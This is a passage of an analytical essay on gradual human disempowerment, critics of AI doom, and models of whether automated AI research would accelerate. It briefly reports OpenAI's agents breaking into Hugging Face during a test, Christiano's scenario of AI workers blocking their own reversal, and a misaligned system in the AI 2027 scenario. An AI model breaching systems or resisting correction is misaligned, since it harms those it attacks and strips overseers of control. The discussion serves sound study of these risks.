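A slow disaster ought to be easier to stop than a sudden one. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. People have resisted technology that threatened them. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers demanded rules on AI when they went on strike in 2023. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise. Countries also regulate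 AI differently, so a uniform worldwide slide into powerlessness seems unlikely.

Jedlička expects open conflict between people who live off AI and people who lose out to it. He thinks anticipation of very advanced AI could cause a major upheaval before such AI exists. If so, the dangerous moment might come early, and the danger might come mostly from people fighting one another.

He is right that people probably wouldn't give up their influence without a fight, but they might lose, as the textile workers did. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and in 2023 the studios still needed writers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, that leverage shrinks as AI improves, so resistance has a better chance early, when the harm is least obvious.

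Competition could make countries less willing to correct course. Christiano expects some states to slow down and then fall behind economically and militarily. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, but one restricts AI and grows by 2% a year while its rival grows by 5%. After 20 years, the first country's economy will be 44% smaller than its rival's. Its citizens might accept that to keep control, but its generals probably wouldn't. Amadori and colleagues note that the pressure to delegate is especially strong in military settings, where commanders fear they can't otherwise keep up with less hesitant opponents. An agreement between rivals could reduce this pressure, but one country can't solve the problem alone.

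Dependence could also leave people unable to correct course. In an interview with AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined that people had delegated their work to 100 billion AI "employees". In his scenario, people would have no other way to get the work done, and almost all the AI workers would oppose reversing the change and could stop it. Such resistance requires AI systems with aims of their own, but people could lack alternatives even if the machines were obedient. A city can't turn off the machines that run its water supply if nobody else can run it.

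People might also fail to notice in time. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes governments that rush from one visible crisis to the next while human influence slowly erodes. The scenario is set decades in the future, so it illustrates the worry but isn't evidence for it.

A slow change can therefore still be too fast for voters. If they need 15 years to notice it and agree on a response, but can reverse it only during the first 10, they will act too late.

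### Looking for a measurable point of no return

A gradual process could still have a point of no return in Kokotajlo's sense, if that point comes when people have lost most of their influence. Kulveit and colleagues list the search for such tipping points as an open research question. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that even for military AI alone, researchers still need a framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment.

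One possible measure is where a government gets its money. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes a tax on AI use, and argues that governments must introduce it before they get most of their revenue from AI and lose their incentive to care for citizens. It compares such governments to oil states, but wrongly claims that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Many citizens of the Gulf states live comfortably but have little political power, which makes them a better example of relative disempowerment.

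To see how the measure might work, suppose a government spends 100 billion dollars a year and collects 70 billion of it from workers. If they stopped working, it would soon run out of money. Twenty years later it collects 30 billion from workers and 150 billion from AI companies. If its costs haven't changed, it could now lose all the workers' taxes and still have money left over.

This measure is practical because finance ministries already collect most of the figures, and each country can track its own. But revenue figures alone can't show that people are permanently disempowered in Sienicki and Sienicki's sense. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, although it also taxes its workers heavily. A government with plenty of AI revenue may still need human soldiers and officials, and voters may still be able to remove it.

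A better test would also check whether the government could survive a strike by its own soldiers and officials, and whether it would have to leave office if it lost an election. Nobody can be sure it would leave until a government refuses to go, which is too late for a warning. The share of state revenue that comes from workers is more useful as an early warning. A parliament could, for example, commit to reviewing who controls the police, the army and public payments once workers supply less than half of the state's income. Where workers still supply most of it, a parliament could adopt such a rule now without changing anything else yet.

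## Why some researchers reject the search for a future moment

Gradual disempowerment, like a takeover or a coup, lies mostly in the future, and some researchers think the future is the wrong place to look. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender want people to focus on the harm AI is doing now. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that even a very powerful technology changes society too slowly to have one decisive moment. Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus doubt that today's systems are turning into the kind of AI that could cause such disasters.

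### Harms that are already under way

Gebru co-led Google's ethical-AI team until 2020, when she refused to take her name off a paper about language models. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. According to TIME, the paper argued that these models are biased because companies chose speed over safety. Bender co-wrote it. The paper also warned that language models make climate change and inequality worse, according to Horgan's *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*.

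Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna extended the argument in their 2025 book, *The AI Con*. In an interview with KQED, they said that people who promise wonders from AI have much in common with people who predict doom. Both groups tend to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, is coming. Bender and Hanna think AGI is not inevitable and may not be a real thing.

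The harms they mean are specific, and AI doesn't have to get any better to cause them. In 2026 their newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, covered Seattle's use of AI to process emergency calls, doctors who record their patients with AI, and the military's dealings with AI companies. It also covered a 24-hour strike by journalists at ProPublica, whose managers had refused to rule out AI-related layoffs. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) adds environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

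Part of the objection is that current harms should take priority because people can check whether a remedy works, which they can't do for a disaster that hasn't happened. If software sends ambulances to the wrong addresses, for example, somebody can count the delays, change the software and check whether the delays stop.

The other part is about who gains from talk of catastrophe. In spring 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on the existential threat of AI. Bender and Hanna attacked the panel on their podcast, in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026). Gebru criticised Sanders too. She argued that calling AI godlike or demonic advertises the companies' products, according to Blockchain News' *Timnit Gebru Critiques TESCREAL Narratives* (2026). Bender told the BBC that the companies' warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power".

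This view has some merit, since investors pay more for a technology that might take over the world than for one that summarises emails. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI companies, also thinks the alarm backfired. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that forecasts of imminent AGI were far from accurate, and that the people who made them wanted to slow AI down but sped it up.

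A warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from it. Irving works for a nonprofit and wants to stop AI development, so he has no product to advertise. It also became harder to call such warnings "unsubstantiated" in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Worrying about future catastrophe might also draw attention away from present harms. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that political effort in several countries is focused on speculative future systems, and gives Britain's AI Security Institute as an example. But the institute's hacking tests measured what existing models could do. In an experiment by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, stories about catastrophe did not make the public care less about present harms, though legislators' time and research money may be scarcer than public concern.

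People who fear a future disaster reply that present and future harms often have the same causes. Gebru complained in 2020 that companies put speed before safety, and people who fear a takeover make the same complaint. Some remedies are the same too. If a city has to keep enough trained staff to answer emergency calls without AI, callers are safer from software errors today, and the city can still switch the software off in ten years. Independent audits and whistleblower protection would also help with both.

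The remedies for present harms and future dangers overlap only partly. Paying artists for their work does nothing to prevent a pandemic, and searching a model for hidden loyalties won't save a journalist's job. Where the remedies differ, someone has to choose between them. The present-harms objection gives a good reason to spend money on problems whose solutions people can test, but it doesn't show that the future dangers are small.

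### Ability is not power

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society, perhaps as much as electricity did. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that more capable systems are not enough to cause this transformation. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and organisations eventually rearrange their work around them. With electricity, the full process took decades. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric power. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also required new ways of hiring and training workers.

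Change is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting the disease from the treatment. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to improve through practice and correction, because developers couldn't let them crash millions of times. The program AlphaZero also learned through practice, but it could beat any human at chess within hours because it practiced by playing against itself.

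The essay distinguishes a system's ability from its power, meaning its capacity to change its surroundings. A more able system causes a catastrophe only if it also gains power and people then lose control of it. Researchers who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a sufficiently able system will gain power whatever people do, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep it from gaining power, using familiar engineering methods such as giving each system only the access its task requires, making its actions reversible, and installing automatic cut-offs like those that halt stock trading in a crash.

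They also distrust estimates of the probability of catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Nobody has a comparable record or model for AI catastrophe, so on this view Irving's 50% is only a personal judgement.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, because the true risk may be zero and research might settle whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Further measurements resolved the question. But the comparison also supports the other side, because a 2% chance would have been a good reason to prepare if those measurements had been impossible.

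Because people can't predict which shock is coming, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and keep functioning. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a fraudulent email to steal passwords. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for an advertisement or a fraud, so email filters and secure browsers are better places to stop the attack. The filters also work against criminals who don't use AI.

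The opposite policy would restrict powerful AI to a few trusted developers. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would be hard to enforce and would make society fragile, because everyone would depend on the same few models and be exposed to the same flaws. They concede that some of their own proposals, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control if one arrived. A government that chooses this form of resilience is therefore betting, to some extent, on which view of AI is right.

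### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors also published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario of a much faster future. A fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its programming and then its research during 2027. By autumn, its best system appears to be misaligned. The clear moment of danger comes when a small committee has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending, the company keeps racing against China, and AI wipes out humanity in 2030. In the other, it slows down and regains control, but a handful of people end up with enormous power.

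In July 2025, Kapoor and one of the scenario's authors attended a two-day workshop where they looked for strong disagreements about the next few years. To their surprise, the effort failed. That November, Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the scenario's authors published a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which shows where they part ways:

| Question | Authors of *AI 2027* | Narayanan and Kapoor |
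|---|---|---|
| When will AI match top humans at virtually everything? | Median estimates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Not soon; people will outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years |
| What happens when AI automates AI research? | Progress accelerates dramatically | A lack of real-world experience may hold it back |
| What if alignment fails? | Other controls fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman | Other controls can help manage the effects |

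Both sides agree that AI is a normal technology until it reaches strong AGI, which they define as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans. If companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, both say the result won't be normal at all. They also agree that alignment is unsolved and that AI should not have autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They want outside auditors to examine AI systems during training and governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

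Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a company can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because they think it would have to learn from slow experience in the world. They don't claim that it would be harmless, so the disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest.

### How the forecasts held up in 2026

Software engineering has gone roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code. Narayanan pointed out in September 2026 that they still need engineers, that they release software only moderately faster, and that the benefits for users remain unclear. Most executives in a survey by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect from AI on jobs or productivity at their firms.

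The dates in *AI 2027* have also slipped. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median estimate for strong AGI was 2028, and two co-authors' medians were both 2031. Seven months later, the three estimates had moved to 2030, 2033 and 2035. These dates are still early, and a delay of a few years wouldn't reduce the danger.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view of control has held up less well. In September 2025, they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that controlling AI without solving alignment didn't seem particularly hard. Ten months later, OpenAI failed to control the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The break-in happened during an internal test, which also fits poorly with their claim that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI.

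They could reply that OpenAI neglected the controls they recommend. Stricter limits on the agents' access might have prevented the attack, and people did catch it. This is a fair defence of the methods, but it doesn't show that companies in a hurry will use them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This result doesn't strictly contradict the prediction, because people often give to charity gladly, but it makes the prediction seem less likely to be right than it did in 2025.

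### Are today's systems on the way to human-level AI?

LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta for years, thinks language models are the wrong kind of system for reaching human-level intelligence. They learn mainly by predicting text, but he thinks that reaching it requires an internal model of how the world works, which lets a system foresee the results of its actions and plan. In September 2026 he still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*.

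In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport says he thinks superintelligence, if it is possible at all, is many key innovations away. Some companies hope their models will discover the missing innovations, but Newport regards this as a way to avoid the technical details.

Language models have nevertheless done things in 2026 that few sceptics expected. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who contrasts a model that couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 with one that solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the hardest in mathematics, in 88 hours. If the proof stands, it is very strong evidence that these models can do more than repeat what people have already worked out. It is weaker evidence about whether they can plan in the physical world,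 because a mathematician can check a proof without running an experiment.

Marcus has long argued that these systems are less reliable in unfamiliar situations than their impressive scores suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor explain how scores can mislead. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge, which language models are good at. Lawyers spend much of their time on judgement, which is hard to grade. Forecasts based on exam scores can mislead in the same way. One Metaculus question defined "human-machine intelligence parity" by performance on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave it a 95% chance by 2040, but that is weak evidence about whether AI will replace anybody's job.

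Both sides could cite 2026 results from ARC-AGI-3, which tests AI systems in unfamiliar environments that people can solve. In March the best AI score was below 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% under standard conditions, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). That result counts against the view that such tests were out of reach for AI. But the same model scored 99.9% when the testers let it use memory-management features that OpenAI had designed, so the score depends heavily on the set-up.

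AI's performance on tasks without clear answers still fits the sceptics' view better. An August 2026 essay that Narayanan and Kapoor list in *At a glance* reports early evidence from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. METR had a similar experience when it asked models to design new evaluations.

A weak product can't refute a forecast for 2030, but some people treated AI's disappointments as proof that AGI isn't imminent. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes a White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, who said the notion of imminent AGI was "effectively proven wrong". Narayanan and Kapoor were puzzled when disappointment with GPT-5 brought them new supporters, because they expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities keep growing quickly.

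LeCun may be right that human-level AI needs a different design. But a language model good enough at AI research could help invent that design, and an attacker doesn't need AGI to break into a hospital's computers. His argument is a reason to expect some disasters later, but it gives little reason to worry less about others.

### When a slow average hides a fast company

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that the whole economy doesn't have to change quickly for something dangerous to happen. Suppose a country has 1,000 companies of equal size. Five of them become ten times as productive, and the rest don't change at all:

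(995 × 1 + 5 × 10) ÷ 1,000 = 1.045

Average productivity rises by 4.5%, which would look like a good year or two of ordinary growth. If the five companies all build AI, the average hides the change that *AI 2027* warns about.

The AI companies are at least trying to change this quickly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted in February that each leading company's effective workforce, counting AI, would grow within a year or two from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands. It is unclear whether more AI workers bring proportionally faster progress. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of a recent acceleration at Anthropic, while the writer Ramez Naam sees no sign of acceleration in AI progress overall.

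A company can also improve its models quickly without changing the world quickly. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* separates the two, and suggests that better models may remove fewer of the barriers to wider change than people often assume. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project team behind *AI 2027*, disputes this, arguing that advanced AI won't necessarily spread slowly. It also argues that control without alignment isn't enough, and that people shouldn't set speculative risks aside or wait until a risk is immediate to prepare for it.

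The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that believers in imminent superintelligence combine claims about where AI is heading with claims about how fast it will get there. Evidence against the speed is often weak evidence against the direction. For example, slow adoption in 2026 is evidence that AI won't transform the economy by 2027, but hardly any evidence that it won't take over AI research by 2035.

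Narayanan has come closer to naming a moment. In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, July 2026), he said that the normal-technology framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He is not especially worried about this. He expects that AI could take over every task that people can specify precisely, and that people would still do the essential but hard-to-define work between those tasks.

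He also thinks people need this remaining work to stay in control. He argues that more capable AI doesn't have to be more dangerous as long as people have enough points at which to inspect and redirect the process. Fully automated self-improvement could remove those points, and he considers it a better target for regulation than computing power or superintelligence, though he doubts it would produce superintelligence. Although he rejects most talk of a decisive moment, he worries about much the same one as Clark, the point at which AI can build its successor without human help.

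## Would automated AI research speed up sharply?

If AI takes over AI research, progress might accelerate until years' worth happens in months, or it might jump once and then slow down. *AI 2027* predicts the acceleration, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt it. Better AI systems can do more research, but researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work.

### One number for two opposing effects

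Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two effects in a single number, r, which is how many times the quality of AI software doubles each time the total research effort put into it doubles. Software here means everything except the chips, such as algorithms, training methods and data. Its quality has doubled when it helps research as much as twice as many copies of the old system would.

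Their simplest example starts with one AI researcher on a fixed set of chips, writing one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. The next doubling takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The one after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in 4.5 months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

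Now suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The second doubling then takes 1.5 months, and every later one is a quarter shorter than the one before. Taken literally, this pattern makes the software infinitely good after eight months. Physical limits would slow progress before then, but nobody knows how far away they are.

The same reasoning works for any r. To double the software once more, the total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, and twice as many AI researchers share it:

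length of next doubling = length of last doubling × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = length of last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes six months, the next takes about 5.3 months at r = 1.2 and about 7.1 months at r = 0.8. At r = 1, every doubling takes six months.

Whether r is above 1 decides whether progress speeds up or slows down, but the starting speed matters a great deal too. Software efficiency was doubling about every six months when Eth and Davidson wrote. They guess that a sudden influx of AI researchers could cut this to a month or two. The rule gives these times for ten doublings, which make the software about 1,000 times as good:

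| r | First doubling takes six months | First doubling takes one month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 years | 2 years |
| 1 | 5 years | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 3 years | 6 months |
| 3 | 16 months | 3 months |

Software at r = 0.8 whose first doubling takes one month completes ten doublings sooner than software at r = 1.2 whose first doubling takes six months. So even if progress slows from the first day of full automation, it could be very fast for a year or two. In Eth and Davidson's example, software at r = 0.7 would still improve about 30-fold in the first year.

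The rule assumes that ten researchers achieve as much in one month as one researcher does in ten months, which overstates the benefit of adding researchers. Correcting this would bring every row of the table closer to the row for r = 1.

### Is r above 1?

Nobody can measure r in a fully automated laboratory, because none exists. Eth and Davidson instead look at how much software improved in the past as more people worked on it. They rely mostly on estimates by Epoch AI:

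| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error from less data | 1.6 |
| Solving logical puzzles | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant field, and the plausible range for r there is 0.8 to 2.4. These estimates cover efficiency, so they exclude improvements that let AI do something new, and they also exclude gains from refining a model after its main training. Eth and Davidson think that including either could raise r by up to a factor of two, and their best guess is roughly 1 to 4.

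Then they lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more chips for experiments each year, while their model keeps the supply fixed. They put the chance of a software-driven explosion at 30% to 60% if hardware stays constant and nobody slows the process down.

The final range depends more on these adjustments than on the measurements. Someone who accepts every historical figure but thinks chips matter a little more than Eth and Davidson do could estimate that r is below 1. Their work makes an explosion plausible, but it can't show that one is more likely than not.

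Even if r starts above 1, it has to fall as software approaches the best that can run on a given set of chips. Eth and Davidson think software can still improve a lot before reaching that limit. By their rough estimate, a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and productive adulthood, while the largest AI training runs in 2025 used close to 10²⁶. If AI could learn as efficiently as people do, those runs would have needed about a hundredth of the computing power.

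### Waiting for chips

An automated laboratory could have 20 million researchers and still have to wait for experiments to finish. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Epoch AI figures that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. Most of the rest went into experiments. If each idea needs a large experiment, doubling the number of researchers mostly increases the number of experiments waiting to run.

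Eth and Davidson think AI researchers could do more research with the same chips. As software becomes more efficient, each experiment needs less computing power. Researchers can also learn from small versions of a system, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. And an AI system could check an experiment for mistakes before it starts, and stop it as soon as the answer is clear.

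Small experiments help less if a method works only at a large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which a system's capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. Suppose T is 100. If A rises from 50 to 100, capability doubles from 5,000 to 10,000. But if A then rises from 100 to 1,000, capability stays at 10,000, because the company doesn't have enough chips to make use of the better algorithms. There is good evidence that past improvements did favour large training runs. This may be a law of the technology, or it may only mean that researchers looked for methods suited to the ever larger runs they were planning.

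Training also takes time, however good the researchers are. If the first training run after full automation takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. At 75%, they would fit into eight months. Eth and Davidson therefore expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, though they admit that faster runs would use up some of the gains in efficiency.

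The supply of chips isn't fixed, either. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. *Three types of intelligence explosion* adds that AI could help design better chips and produce more of them, so progress might accelerate even if better software alone were not enough. These feedback loops would probably be slower, because they depend on factories and construction, which can meet local opposition. Such opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

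### The last tenth of the work

Some research tasks may resist automation for years. If 10% of the work can't be sped up and AI does the other 90% s times as fast, the whole process runs

1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9/s)

times as fast. When s is 20, research goes 6.9 times as fast. Even when s is infinite, it goes only ten times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much one faster part improves a whole system.

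At Anthropic, Claude already writes code so quickly that human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Choosing what to work on may be harder to hand over to AI than reviewing code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares Claude to an employee gaining experience, who is first told to fix a broken button, later investigates why a network is slow, and eventually decides what the team should build next quarter. Judgement about what to build is part of what separates today's AI from a system that could design its own successor.

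Eth and Davidson point out, though, that if AI took over 95% of the tasks, researchers could shift to the remaining 5% and put 20 times as much effort into it. This would help a lot with code review, which people can divide among themselves, but it wouldn't let a company decide its research direction 20 times as fast.

The bottleneck can also be technical. If a training run has two necessary steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient, the whole run still needs about half as much computing power as before. Cunningham and colleagues think growth spurts are likely, with rapid progress on the parts AI is good at followed by a slowdown when the other parts start to dominate.

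Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly clears the branches it can reach, but that doesn't mean it will soon clear the whole tree. A company might therefore report impressive gains just before those gains run out. A better robot could reach higher branches, so the comparison leaves open whether AI improves fast enough to keep finding more gains.

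Acceleration could also remain confined to tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. AI might then become extremely good at making algorithms faster without getting much better at running a business or a biology laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than broad acceleration.

### What the companies have measured

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on AI's share of its research. Its index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where it works without humans. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less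 than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. A model might overrate how much another model contributed, or miss a decision that two people made in person. But the rise from under 1% to 26% is probably too large for such errors to explain all of it. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor its key metrics.

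The index measures who does the work, not how fast AI improves. Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. That is reassuring about the present, but both sides could have predicted it, because automating a quarter of the work would speed up research only modestly, even if AI did its share instantly.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built what it calls an automated research intern, a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person several days. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention. The claim is OpenAI's own, and its definition covers only well-defined tasks, which leaves out much of what makes research difficult.

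Spending on AI inside OpenAI has risen even faster. A company chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from close to zero in February to about $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the steep rise in late July came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also said in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. These figures show that researchers find AI useful, or at least that their employer lets them use a lot of it, but they don't measure how much more the researchers discover.

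Ramez Naam sees no upward trend in OpenAI's data on real research tasks. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's estimate that its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks has doubled since March. Naam and OpenAI may be looking at different tasks, and an outsider can't easily tell which tasks matter most for progress.

Staff surveys give the most dramatic estimates, which are probably also the least reliable. Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated gains of 1.4 to 2 times. People are bad at judging this, and a METR study from early 2025 found that AI actually slowed experienced programmers down. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample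 size and how it framed the questions. METR also criticised the report for overlooking that research could accelerate substantially before AI automates all of it.

### What outsiders have tested

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results. A partial repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. The test covered only two cases, and both models are older than GPT-6 Astra, but it comes closer to real research than most benchmarks.

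METR tested whether AI agents could improve code that experts had already spent a long time optimizing. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which contestants have made training 33 times as fast through 82 successive improvements. METR gave six AI models the code from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The agents made only small contributions.

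METR estimates that people spend about $2,500 worth of work on each further 1% of speed, so $10,000 of their work would buy about 4%. The estimate is very uncertain and comes from an AI model's guesses and interviews with just two contributors. The result fits the apple-picking comparison, since the agents started after people had taken the easy gains. The agents might find far larger gains in a new training method.

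Benchmark results for one model are more worrying. *Over eight months of progress in two* argues that with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic made about half a year's normal progress in two months on Epoch AI's combined index of AI capabilities. A single jump may be due to luck or a larger training run, or it may be the start of a faster trend. Naam's view that AI progress overall hasn't accelerated is some evidence against a faster trend.

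### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate whether AI progress can already sustain its own acceleration. They multiply three numbers:

1. The return to research, meaning how much algorithms improve as research effort grows. This plays the same role as r.
2. How much research effort grows as AI becomes more capable.
3. How much more capable AI becomes as algorithms improve.

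Progress speeds up by itself if the product of the three numbers is greater than 1. The paper uses 1 for the return to research, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. It uses 6.5 for the response of capability to better algorithms, measured in points on Epoch AI's index. Each additional point therefore has to make research more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, more productive. One point is the difference between the scores of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

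The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. Even if Anthropic's staff really have become four times as productive since then, the gain per point is only about 9%:

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

At 15% per point, they would have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, so the true gain per point over this period may well be below 9%.

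This is the best available calculation of its kind, but its conclusion is fragile. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely, and the threshold depends on which one is right. If everything else in the formula stays the same, it changes as follows:

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times (the figure used in the paper) | 15% |
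| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

The tenfold estimate also comes from a source the paper cites. If it is correct, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold because companies are using far more AI, and that would raise the threshold.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If staff became 1.5 times as productive over the first ten points and reached four times their original productivity over the last six, the average gain would still be 9% per point, but the gain over the last six would be about 18% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gains to be increasing. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

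The calculation is therefore decent evidence that AI progress was not sustaining its own acceleration for most of 2025 and early 2026. It is much weaker evidence about the autumn of 2026, and almost no evidence about 2028.

### Forecasts

In a METR pilot study from August 2025, the median expert estimated a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, counting both computing power and better algorithms. The median superforecaster, a person with an excellent forecasting record, estimated 8%. Participants answered before AI wrote most of the code at Anthropic, so their estimates might be higher today.

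The companies expect to automate AI research soon. CSET notes that OpenAI aims to build a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Clark gives a 60% chance that a system able to build its successor will exist by the end of that year. Neither the goal nor the forecast covers how fast progress would be afterwards. If r is 0.7 and chips are scarce, each new model could take longer to build than the last even if OpenAI meets its goal.

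Anthropic describes three possible futures, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Progress could stall, which the company considers unlikely because it sees no sign of flattening. AI could keep making people more productive while they remain in charge, so that 100 employees do the work of 10,000 or more. Or AI could take over its own development completely. Anthropic thinks it is now on the second of these paths.

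### What each answer would change

A sharp acceleration would strengthen the case for treating the automation of AI research as the most dangerous moment. It would also increase the danger from the first system able to overpower humanity, because developers would have little time to study the slightly weaker systems before it. A company with a four-month lead could end up with AI far beyond anything its rivals or its government had, which is Davidson's main fear about exclusive access. Narayanan and Kapoor's plan would work less well, because hospitals and power companies can't build resilience in a few months.

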